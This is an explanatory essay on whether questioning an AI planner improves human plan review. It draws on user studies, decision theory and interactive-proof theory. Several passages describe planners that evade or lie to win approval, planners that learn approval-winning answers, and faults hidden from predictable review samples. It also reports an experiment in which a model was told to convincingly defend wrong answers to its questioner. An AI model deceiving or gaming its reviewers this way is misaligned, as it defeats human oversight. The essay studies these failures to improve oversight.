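# Questioning an AI's plan versus reading a fixed summary of it: does interactive review improve human judgment?

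## What is compared when a reviewer reads a summary or questions a plan

AI systems now carry out whole tasks for people, such as writing and running software, filling in web forms and moving data between computers. Many first draw up a plan, which is an ordered list of actions for reaching a goal. The planner is the AI system that proposes the plan, and the reviewer is the person who must approve, reject or change it.

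Reviewers need help mainly because plans get long. Weld and Bansal wrote in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) that a person can easily spot the problem in a short plan for a robot, but larger plans can overwhelm them. They also wrote that, whatever the plan's length, a formally correct planning program can still produce a disaster, because its model of the world contains unspoken assumptions and people state their goals incompletely. The reviewer therefore has to compare the plan with information that nobody gave the planner.

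A static summary presents a long plan as text or a graphic that stays the same whatever the reviewer wants to know. In interactive interrogation, the reviewer's questions or manipulations determine what appears next. Real products mix the two. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, list what current agents show their users: an overview of the planned steps, descriptions of each action and the reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, citations, screenshots and, in some systems, a request for approval before a consequential step.

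### An invented example: moving a hospital's records

Suppose a hospital wants to move its patient records to new storage over a weekend, and an AI planner proposes 40 steps. The first 22 steps copy the records. Step 23 deletes the old backups, which by then are the only other complete set. The plan doesn't test whether the new copy is complete and readable until step 31. If the copy is damaged, the hospital has nothing to restore from.

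The reviewer receives a one-page summary, and its only line on the matter is that old storage is retired after the move. This is accurate, because the copying does come first, but most readers will assume that somebody checks the move before the storage is retired. The order of steps 23 and 31 makes the plan dangerous, and the summary omits it. Any one-page summary of 40 steps has to omit something. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found this trade-off in their study of an agent that works in a web browser. A list of steps detailed enough to expose errors overwhelmed people, while a summary of the overall process could hide errors in how the agent had executed it.

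### Four ways of questioning a plan

The reviewer might question this plan by drilling down into its details, asking follow-up questions, posing counterfactuals or running what-if simulations. Each method draws its answer from a different source, which affects how far the reviewer can trust it.

Drill-down means opening a summarised item to see the detail beneath it, which is taken directly from the plan. *Explanation Ontology* (Chari and colleagues, 2020), a classification of the explanations that AI systems can give, calls the corresponding type "trace based" because it lays out the sequence of steps by which a system reached its result. A reviewer who opens the line about old storage will see step 23. That may not be enough, because the fault lies in the order of steps 23 and 31, and neither step is remarkable on its own. After reading step 23, the reviewer still has to look for step 31.

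The record beneath a summary may also be another account written by the system. In the browser study, one participant asked the agent to put a pizza in an online shopping cart. The agent's log showed that it had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two in the cart.

The planner answers a follow-up question in words. Weld and Bansal imagined users asking why a system believed something, or why it had not reached some other conclusion. In the hospital example, "Does anything irreversible happen before we have tested the new copy?" would expose the fault at once, if the planner reads its own plan correctly. A vaguer question, such as whether the old data is safe during the move, could draw the reply that the backups stay in place until copying is complete, which is true but would leave the reviewer worse informed than before. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues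 also note, from earlier research, that generative AI's explanations may not match the process that produced its output.

A counterfactual query asks what the planner would do, or what would follow, if some condition were different. Research on explainable AI often uses "counterfactual" more narrowly. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) defines a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to a case that would lead the system to a different prediction. The broader sense is more useful for a plan. If a reviewer asks, "What would you do if the new copy proved incomplete?", the obvious answer is to restore from the old backups, and asking where those backups are will then lead the reviewer to step 23. The planner can answer by predicting its own behaviour, or someone can change the condition, run the planner again and compare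 the two plans, which also gives evidence of what it actually does. Both methods depend on choosing a relevant condition. If the reviewer asks about a slow network, the planner may produce a sensible new timetable that still includes step 23.

In a what-if simulation, the reviewer picks inputs and a model of the plan's consequences computes the results, so the planner doesn't have to answer anything. In *PRAXA*, Gathani, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed the what-if tools described in 134 research papers and found that all of them had input variables, an output variable and a mechanism that turns the inputs into a prediction. They also found that the field has no settled vocabulary, so "scenario modelling", "sensitivity analysis" and "counterfactual analysis" often name similar operations. With a good model of the hospital's storage, the reviewer could set two files in a hundred to arrive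 corrupted and see that those records would be permanently lost.

That can happen only if the model includes corruption and backups, and the reviewer has usually had no say in what it includes. End users defined the model themselves in fewer than 1% of the papers that Gathani and colleagues analysed. The tools in those papers were also consistently built around a single output. If the hospital's simulator predicts only hours of downtime, every result will look fine, however many times the reviewer runs it.

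### Not knowing what to ask

All four methods work best for a reviewer who already half suspects the problem. An experiment with a coding agent suggests how often people lack that suspicion. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python hand small tasks to an agent and check its work. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, one that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants knew that passing those checks did not guarantee correct code. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent anything, but they still left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved. Some ran only generic checks, some ran tests that could not have exposed the defect, and some produced the evidence and misread it.

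Knowledge of the subject seems to have helped. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These groups are small, and checking finished code differs from approving a plan in advance. Approving a plan is, if anything, harder, because a reviewer cannot try out the deletion of a hospital's backups the way a programmer can run code.

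A static summary has an advantage here because its writer may know what to worry about. If the hospital required every summary to list the irreversible steps and any checks that come before them, the reviewer would learn about step 23 without having to think of the question. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of condensing an agent's record, all with screenshots that people could open. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the process and 65% of the time with a list of requirements met and assumptions made. The study had only twelve participants, and each layout came with different tasks, so the size of the gap is rough. The result still suggests that the comparison depends a great deal on which summary is used, since questioning can more easily outperform a bad one.

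### Outcomes to keep apart

Accuracy is the share of plans a reviewer judges correctly, by approving sound ones and stopping faulty ones. Approving the plan would be a mistake even if the hospital's copy came through perfectly and deleting the backups did no harm, so what happens over the weekend doesn't show whether the verdict was right. Experimenters usually get round this by planting known faults in the plans.

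A careless reviewer can still score well on accuracy. If nine plans in ten are sound, someone who approves everything will be right 90% of the time but will never catch a fault. Researchers therefore also measure overreliance, which is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and underreliance, which is rejecting output that is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 16 reported accuracy, 13 overreliance and only 8 underreliance. A test of questioning that omits underreliance can be misleading, because a tool that makes reviewers suspicious of everything will reduce overreliance and seem successful even if they reject many good plans.

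Some of those experiments used a finer measure, which separates people whom the AI misled from people who would have made the same mistake alone. It requires participants to decide first without help, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments. The measure is hard to apply to plan review, because few reviewers will have drafted their own 40 steps before seeing the planner's.

Confidence is how sure the reviewer feels. Calibration is how well that feeling matches the actual rate of being right. When a well-calibrated reviewer approves plans with 90% confidence, about nine in ten of them are sound. The coding experiment shows that confidence and accuracy can be only loosely connected. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Halfway through the session, they saw how their first solutions had fared. The share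 of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%, but their average confidence on those tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with the reverse pattern. Seeing an AI's explanation after its answer made people more confident, but their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

The hospital has to weigh the time a review takes against the value of the faults it finds. Time also makes the two methods harder to compare, because people who question a plan usually spend longer on it and might have done as well by rereading the summary for just as long. In *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, Bertrand, Viard and colleagues (2023) reviewed 48 studies of interactive explanations and concluded that these explanations improve the joint performance of person and AI but take longer, with conflicting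 results on overconfidence. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 where they missed it. Some of the extra minutes presumably went into repairing the code, so the difference overstates how much patience alone would help.

Satisfaction covers whether reviewers liked the process, found it helpful or would choose it again. Felt understanding is reviewers' own report of having understood the plan. Both are easy to measure, but neither can show whether judgment improved. Reviewers who miss a step in the plan don't know they missed it, so they can't report it on a questionnaire.

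An older experiment shows that such ratings can mislead. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge from photographs whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a given level, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. Sometimes the advice came with a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised, and sometimes with four pictures of meals it had classed as similar. Of the 65 people who saw both, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients and 65% trusted it more. But when the advice was wrong, people answered correctly 48% of the time with the ingredients and 63% of the time with the pictures. A team that had asked only about preference would have chosen the version with which people caught fewer of the AI's errors. Both explanations were fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether questioning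 an AI helps, but a study of plan review that relied on ratings would be open to the same error.

### Informational parity

Suppose an experimenter gives one group of reviewers the hospital's one-page summary and gives another group a screen on which they can open any of the 40 steps. The second group catches the early deletion more often. This doesn't show that questioning helped, because only the second group had access to the text of step 23, and the first group couldn't have found the deletion however carefully they read the summary.

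Informational parity means that both groups have access to the same content. Here the experimenter could establish it by stapling the full list of steps to the summary. If the group with the screen still did better, the advantage would have to come from choosing what to look at or from the screen's layout. Kölmel and colleagues argue that many earlier comparisons of static and interactive explanations lacked parity, so some of the reported gains in understanding may be due to extra information. In their own experiment, which held the content equal, control over the explanations did not measurably improve understanding.

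Giving both groups the same information is easy for drill-down but harder for follow-up questions, because the planner writes its answers on the spot. One solution would be to give each reader in the static group a transcript of someone else's questions and the planner's answers. Both groups would then see the same answers, but only the interactive group would have chosen the questions.

A hospital choosing a review tool to buy may not care where the benefit comes from, as long as the tool helps reviewers catch the deletion. The source matters more when the hospital is deciding what to build. If the benefit comes from the content, a longer or better-written summary could provide it to every reviewer, including those who would never have thought to ask about the backups.

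## The argument that asking questions cannot hurt, and what it assumes

The general case for questioning a plan rests on a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good proved that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. If answers are free, a rational reviewer therefore loses nothing on average by asking before deciding. The idea predates Good's paper. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in which Frank Ramsey sketched a version.

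### A worked example and the proof

Suppose one plan in ten is harmful. Approving a sound plan gains 10, approving a harmful one loses 100, and rejecting any plan gains 0. A reviewer who can't ask anything should reject the plan, because approving it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average.

Now suppose the reviewer can ask one question, with no penalty for asking, and the answer is bad for 60% of harmful plans and 5% of sound ones. A good answer lowers the probability of harm from 10% to about 4.5%, and a bad answer raises it to about 57%. The reviewer should approve after a good answer and reject after a bad one. Sound plans that pass contribute 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 8.55 and harmful plans that pass subtract 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4, so the policy has an expected value of 4.55.

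| Policy | Value when the answer is good | Value when the answer is bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always approve | 4.55 | −5.55 | −1 |
| Always reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hear the answer, then choose | 4.55 | 0 | 4.55 |

The table contains the whole proof in miniature. A reviewer who decides in advance has to take one of the first two rows complete. A reviewer who hears the answer first can take the larger number in each column, and those larger numbers can't add up to less than either row. Skyrms gives the general version. Write P(s, e) for the probability that the plan is in state s (sound or harmful) and draws answer e, and U(a, s) for the value of taking action a in that state. Then

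Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ P(s, e) U(a, s) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ P(s, e) U(a, s)

The left side is the value of choosing after hearing the answer, and the right side is the value of choosing now. They are equal when one action is best whatever the answer is, so a question has value only if at least one possible answer would change the decision.

The theorem concerns averages, so a true answer can still do harm in a particular case. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so this person plans to stay in. They then learn that it isn't raining, which raises the expected value of going out to 10, and they go. If the day is windy, they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have had by staying in. They made no mistake, and they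 were right to want the information before they had it.

### What has to be true of the answers and the reviewer

The argument assumes that answers are free, and Ahmed and Salow specify in *Don't Look Now* that this rules out losses of time and opportunity as well as money. If answers are free, there is never a reason to stop asking. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) similarly concludes that buyers who can inspect goods at no charge will want to inspect more and more. If answers aren't free, the reviewer can subtract the loss from asking each question from the value it adds. In the example, a second question with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the first's, would raise the value from 4.55 to about 6.52, and a third would raise it to about 7.08. If the loss is 1 per question, the first two are worth asking and the third isn't. Real follow-ups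 are probably worth less, because a planner that has misread its own plan will tend to misread it every time.

The reviewer also has to know how reliable the answers are. Suppose harmful plans draw bad answers only 5% of the time, the same as sound plans, but the reviewer still believes the figure is 60% and so approves after every good answer, as before. Sound plans still add 8.55 to the policy's expected value, but the harmful plans that pass now subtract 0.1 × 0.95 × 100 = 9.5, which leaves −0.95. Without the question, the reviewer would have rejected every plan and lost nothing.

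This is consistent with Good's theorem, which is about what the reviewer expects. Ahmed and Salow stress the same point with the example of a racing tip. The listener needn't think the tipster is reliable but must have some opinion about the tipster's reliability, and listening is better only according to the listener's own prior beliefs. The mistaken reviewer expects to gain 4.55 and would keep expecting it until the harmful plans were discovered. But the question needn't be very good to be worth asking. With the other numbers unchanged, a reviewer who approves after every good answer is better off asking as long as more than 14.5% of harmful plans produce a bad answer.

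A reviewer who knew the question was useless could ignore the answer and reject the plan at no loss, but only if the rules allowed it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that free information can have negative value for agents who hold a range of probabilities and judge each option by its worst case, if they have to act on that information. An ordinary reviewer can be in a similar position when an organisation's rules require approval of any plan that passes the standard questions. If those questions are useless, the reviewer will lose 0.95 per plan on average, even knowing that they are useless.

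Skyrms adds that the agent must be certain that they will update correctly and then choose the best action. One of his counterexamples is a compulsive loser, who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst option. A more familiar case might be a reviewer who finds any conversation with the planner reassuring and approves the plan whatever the answer. In the example, that reviewer again scores −1 per plan, which is worse than someone who never asked.

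Finally, asking must not change what the reviewer is asking about. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) gives a related condition, that the agent's actions must not change the probabilities of the states, and notes that information can lower expected utility when they do. A planner might rewrite a plan while answering questions about it, so that the reviewer approves a different plan from the one they examined. A planner might also adapt to its reviewers. If developers train it on which answers win approval, it may begin to give the same answers about harmful plans as about sound ones, and the 60% measured earlier will no longer hold.

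Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem doesn't favour questions over documents. Pettigrew presents a more general result of Hosiasson's: if two sources have the same cost and one reveals everything the other does and more, the more informative source is never worth less. The complete list of 40 steps in the hospital's plan reveals at least as much as any answer the planner could derive from it. A reviewer with unlimited time and perfect attention should therefore read the list. Questions about what is in the plan can be more useful than the list only because real reviewers have limited time, and a well-chosen question may take them to steps 23 and 31 sooner than reading would.

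### Why omission can stop paying

Pettigrew gives an example in which the answer depends on what the person answering wants to hide. Either the chief executive, the finance chief or the operations chief of a company has committed fraud. The chief executive's assistant knows who did it and is loyal to the chief executive. If the finance chief or the operations chief is guilty, the assistant will name that person. If the chief executive is guilty, the assistant will say it was one of the other two. An investigator who thinks all three are equally likely to be guilty must decide whether to take a step that gains 1 if the chief executive is innocent and loses 3 otherwise. The step's average value is −1/3, so an investigator who doesn't ask the assistant will decline it. But every possible answer clears the chief executive, so an investigator who asks and takes the answer at face value will always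 go ahead, which is worse on average than not asking.

The investigator could do much better by considering why the assistant gave that answer. The assistant gives the vague reply only if the chief executive is guilty, so the reply shows that the executive is guilty. Pettigrew reports a general result by the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield that, in such cases, the ideal policy is to update on the fact of having received the evidence, and not just on its content.

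Two papers from 1981 apply similar reasoning to sellers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie but may keep quiet. If the label gives no number, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". A label promising at least six must mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. Because buyers will assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best to state the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the same for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. If the buyer can tell that something is missing and is extremely sceptical about it, the salesman does best to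 disclose everything relevant.

Read this way, the hospital's summary would have been enough. It mentioned no test before the old storage is retired, and a fully sceptical reader would infer that none was planned, since a planner seeking approval would have mentioned one.

But a one-page summary of a 40-step plan has to leave out reassuring facts as well as alarming ones, so a reader who assumed the worst about every omission would reject every plan. Milgrom analyses a version of this problem in which the buyer can take in only a fixed number of the salesman's facts. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer expects this and isn't misled, but never learns the other facts.

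Limited space doesn't justify omitting a fact that the reviewer asks about directly. Suppose a plan deletes something before testing the new copy, and the reviewer asks whether it does. The planner can admit it, deny it, or evade the question. An admission gives the reviewer the missing fact, and the reviewer can catch a false denial by reading the plan's steps. Evasion still omits the fact, but because the planner could have stated it in one line, the reviewer has good reason to assume that the plan does delete something first.

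This works only if several conditions hold. The claim must be specific enough to check. Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. Checking must also be easy and must come in time. Grossman's buyers can check after the sale because they can return a diamond that proves too light, but the hospital can't undo the deletion of its backups. And the reviewer must know that the planner has the information. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but an AI planner may have failed to notice that its steps are in a dangerous order. If it then denies that there is a problem, it is making an honest mistake, which a reviewer watching for evasion won't detect.

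### When nobody can check the answer

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that carry no penalty for the speaker and that the listener can't verify. Grossman and Milgrom both assume that there are no lies, and their argument fails without that assumption. Suppose a planner gives whatever answer will win approval and the reviewer can't check it. The planner then gives the good answer for every plan, sound or harmful. A reviewer who believes the answer approves everything, which is worth −1 per plan in the earlier example. A reviewer who understands the situation ignores the answer and rejects every plan, which is worth 0, so asking hasn't helped. Unverified answers can still be informative if the planner has the same aims as the reviewer and so has no reason to mislead, but a reviewer who could be sure of that would have less need to review the plan.

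Checking helps a good deal even when it misses most lies. If the planner lies about every harmful plan, and the reviewer catches one lie in five but wrongly rejects 5% of sound plans, then approving the remaining plans is worth 0.55. That is far below 4.55 but better than rejecting everything.

Grossman also considers sellers whose claims are too costly to verify. These sellers can guarantee the result instead, as a lawyer does by charging much less for a lost case than for a won one. A company that sells AI planners could put such a guarantee in a fixed document without answering any questions, though compensation wouldn't restore lost patient records.

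### Which premise fails in practice

Questioning can mislead a reviewer even without deceit. A confirmatory question is one chosen or phrased so that the likely answer supports what the asker already believes. The answer may be much the same whether the plan is sound or harmful, so a reviewer who is reassured by it has overestimated its reliability, as in the calculation that ended at −0.95. A what-if simulation that leaves out the main danger can lead to the same mistake, because the result would look good either way.

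People can also update wrongly on the answers they get. Some give weight to an answer that has no bearing on the decision, and some grow more certain merely because they ran the simulation themselves. Others look at a data set in fifty ways and believe the most striking pattern. Like the investigator who took the loyal assistant at face value, they consider what the evidence shows but not how it reached them.

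When a planner anticipates its questioner, its past reliability is no longer a guide to its present reliability, and computer scientists have designed review procedures for provers that answer strategically. Long questioning sessions violate the premise that getting answers takes no time or effort. But all the premises can hold even if a reviewer never thinks to ask about the backups, because Good's theorem gives the value of a question the reviewer has already thought of and doesn't help the reviewer think of it.

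## Interactive proofs and static certificates as models of plan review

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a verifier with little computing power can question a prover who may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The prover tries to convince the verifier that a statement is true. In plan review, the planner is the prover and the reviewer is the verifier. Researchers compare proofs that the verifier reads once with proofs that the verifier obtains by asking questions, which is close to comparing a static summary with interactive questioning.

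### Proofs that a verifier reads once

A static certificate is a fixed piece of text that lets a verifier confirm a claim quickly, however hard the text was to find. For example, two graphs, each a set of numbered points with lines joining some of them, are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. The renumbering is a certificate that the graphs are isomorphic, because the verifier can apply it and compare the lines. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate like this and no text can pass as a certificate for a "no". The certificate's length and the time needed to check it must grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length.

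The hospital's one-page summary isn't a certificate in this sense, because nobody could confirm from it that the plan was sound. The closest equivalent to a certificate would be the full list of steps with a checkable argument attached.

If a verifier follows fixed rules, letting it choose each question in light of the last answer does not increase the range of problems it can verify. University of Ottawa's *CSI 5138* (2023), a set of lecture notes on computational complexity, explains that a prover who knows the rules can predict every question and answer them all in the first message. The verifier then checks that the rules would have produced those questions and that the conversation ends in acceptance. The transcript therefore serves as a certificate, which means the problem is in NP. The textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* writes this result as dIP = NP, where the d stands for a deterministic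 verifier, one who makes no random choices.

Much the same applies to an organisation that asks the same published questions about every plan. The planner could print its answers under the summary, and the reviewer would be just as hard to fool. Live questions might still save a tired reviewer some reading, but the theorem doesn't account for savings of that size.

### Questions the prover cannot predict

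Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined interactive proofs in 1985 and let the verifier toss coins. László Babai independently proposed a version in which the prover sees the results of the tosses. Chance brings some risk of error, so the definition has two conditions:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, some prover can make the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3.
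- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever the prover does.

The exact fractions don't matter, because the verifier can make both error rates as small as needed by repeating the procedure and taking the majority result. But if the verifier must never accept a false claim, the class of provable claims shrinks back to NP, as *Interactive proofs* notes.

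The standard example is a proof that two graphs are *not* isomorphic. Nobody knows a short certificate for this in general, since the obvious one would list every possible renumbering and show that it fails. With coins, one round goes as follows:

1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs by tossing a coin and renumbers its points at random.
2. The verifier shows the prover the result and asks which graph it came from.
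3. The verifier rejects the claim if the answer is wrong.

If the graphs differ in more than their numbering, a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If they are the same apart from numbering, the shuffled graph could equally well have come from either one, so any answer is right half the time. A prover making a false claim therefore passes one round with probability 1/2 and 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million.

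The verifier has to hide the coin here, because a prover who saw it could always answer correctly. But Goldwasser and Michael Sipser later proved that any interactive proof can be redesigned so that the prover sees every toss as it happens. The prover still can't see future tosses, so it has to commit to each answer without knowing the next question.

This example has two limitations as a model for review. The University of Ottawa notes give evidence that short written proofs of non-isomorphism probably exist, and the same evidence applies to anything that can be proved interactively in a fixed number of rounds. Mennicke (2026), in *Complexity Theory*, adds that the verifier is convinced without learning why the claim is true and couldn't convince anyone else, since the verifier could have written the whole transcript alone. Such a transcript would be useless to a reviewer who had to justify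 an approval to a hospital's board.

### The sum-check protocol

Much larger gains come from proofs whose number of rounds grows with the size of the problem. The main tool is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced around 1990. It lets a verifier check the total of a very large sum without adding up all its terms. The terms are the values of a polynomial when each of its variables is 0 or 1, so 30 variables give more than a billion terms.

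An example with two variables shows the method. Let g(x, y) = x + y + xy, where x and y are each 0 or 1. Its four values are 0, 1, 1 and 3, so the total is 5, but the prover claims 6. The prover and the verifier both work with remainders after division by 101, so there are 101 possible numbers.

The verifier asks for the sum over y as a formula in x. The true formula is 3x + 1. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 5, so sending it would expose the false total of 6. The prover has to send a different formula, such as 4x + 1, whose values add up to 6. The verifier then picks a random number for x, say 7, where the prover's formula gives 4 × 7 + 1 = 29. With x fixed, the verifier can compute the sum over y directly: g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 7 + 15 = 22. This doesn't match 29, so the verifier rejects the claim. The two formulas agree only at x = 0, so the false claim had a 1 in 101 chance of passing.

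With more variables, the prover sends a new formula for each variable, and the verifier sets that variable to a new random number. A lying prover has to defend a new false statement in each round. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so with n variables and a modulus of p, a lie goes undetected with probability at most about nd/p. The verifier can make this probability tiny by choosing a large p. For thirty variables, the verifier needs about thirty short exchanges instead of a billion additions.

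Logical statements can be turned into polynomials by writing "A and B" as a product and "not A" as 1 − A. Adi Shamir used this to prove that IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs, equals PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length, however long it takes. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP. According to *Interactive proofs*, before this result the general feeling was that questions and coin flips extended NP only slightly.

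### Turning the questions back into a document

Live questioning is inconvenient when many people need to check the same claim. The Fiat–Shamir transform avoids this by turning an interactive proof in which the prover can see the verifier's coin flips into a fixed document. The prover runs the conversation alone and computes each "random" question with a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a random-looking number. The hash function's input is everything the prover has written so far, so changing an answer changes the later questions. Readers recompute the hashes and check the answers.

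The document would be sound if the hash function were truly random, but a real hash function is a program that the prover can study in advance. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, exploited this against a popular proof system based on GKR, a sum-check-based protocol for checking long computations. For every choice of hash function, they could construct a computation and a false claim about its output, with a proof that the verifier would accept. They could also rewrite any computation, without changing its behavior, so that they could "prove" it gave whatever output they wanted. Earlier examples of this failure had all involved protocols designed to fail.

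In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security writer Bruce Schneier found the result exciting in theory but expected no real-world break-ins, because the situations where it applies are still highly contrived. Cryptographers still treat the gap between live and Fiat–Shamir proofs as real. For example, *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) proves a live version of GKR sound but makes no claim about the Fiat–Shamir version.

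The attack works only if the prover controls the computation as well as the proof. A planner has similar control, since it writes both the plan and the answers about it. If the planner can predict which steps a reviewer will sample, it can keep the plan's faults out of those steps. So the reviewer should draw the sample after the plan is final, using randomness the planner can't predict.

### A fallible person as the verifier

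These theorems assume a verifier who never makes a mistake. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) replace that verifier with a person who has limited time and sometimes gets a check wrong, and the prover is a large language model (LLM).

The main example is a conference schedule that an LLM has labelled free of conflicts. Before the conversation, the organiser writes out every requirement: each session must suit its speakers and room, and sessions that share a speaker or a room must not overlap. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the LLM for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. Suppose Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel that starts at 10:15. If the organiser draws that requirement and compares the times correctly, the check fails regardless of the LLM's answer. The organiser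 rejects the schedule after a single failed check.

Two bounds describe each round. The first, q, is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. With J requirements, at least one of them broken, q is 1 − 1/J. The second, c, is the lowest probability that the person does carry out the check correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every bungled check, so its overall chance of passing is at most

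q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The organiser keeps an evidence score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/q̄. If δ is the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim, the organiser accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for a tolerance of 5%. If the rounds run out first, the organiser rejects it.

The first theorem proves soundness, meaning that a false claim has at most probability δ of ever being accepted, even if the LLM adapts its answers to everything that has happened so far. When the claim is false, the score is multiplied by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise drops to zero. Its average therefore never rises above 1, so it can reach 20 at most one time in 20.

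The second theorem, on completeness, also uses a, the lowest probability that an honest LLM gives an adequate answer. If enough evidence can accumulate in time, the probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product of a × c over all the rounds. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to be accepted but also gives a true claim another chance to be rejected. With q = 1/2, a = 1 and a person who is right 90% of the time, it takes six checks to bring the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%, and a true claim is then guaranteed only a 53% chance of acceptance. If the person is right 99% of the time, five checks are enough and the guarantee is 95%.

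Zhang and colleagues use this trade-off to show how many small checks can succeed where one large check fails. In their example, a reviewer checks an LLM's multiplication of two 20-by-20 grids of numbers. The reviewer can redo the whole multiplication, which exposes any error if done perfectly, or multiply both sides by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. The second check takes much less arithmetic and exposes a wrong product at least half the time. The goal is to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a right one at least 90% of the time.

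| Review | Wrong product accepted, at most | Right product accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five small checks meet both targets. One slip in the full multiplication may let a wrong answer through, whereas the small checks let one through only if it passes all five. But the calculation assumes that a person completes the full multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time and each small check about 99% of the time, and nobody has measured either rate. When Zhang and colleagues halved the assumed mental load of the full multiplication, it also met both targets, and it accepted correct products more reliably than the five checks did.

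The organiser's schedule is short enough that reading everything works much better than random questioning. Its ten sessions produce 100 requirements, and a random draw may have only one chance in 100 of hitting the broken one. With a person who is right 90% of the time, the organiser would need 332 passed checks, but only planned for 20. If four rounds in five went to follow-up questions prompted by the conversation, the number would rise to 1,663, because only the random draws provide a guarantee. Going through all 100 requirements once would settle the question, if the organiser made no mistakes.

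The analysis also leaves open whether conversation adds anything to a static display of the same small pieces of evidence. Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment with three groups. One would make a single overall check, the second would check small pieces from a fixed, indexed file, and the third would request the same pieces from the LLM. Because the second and third groups would have the same information, comparing them would isolate the value of asking.

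So far they have run only simulations, with a second LLM in place of the human reviewer. The table shows how often the questioning model accepted the other model's first answer unchanged. GPQA Diamond is a set of hard science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is a harder set from many fields.

| Test | Answering model / questioning model | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
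|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

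Haiku separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well on the first test and not at all on the second, perhaps because it lacked the knowledge to challenge the harder answers. In two further runs on the 198 GPQA questions, the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer. In one of these runs, they also told it that its questioner was a smaller model and that it should keep its defence convincing. Haiku accepted 18 wrong answers in that run and 12 in the other, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

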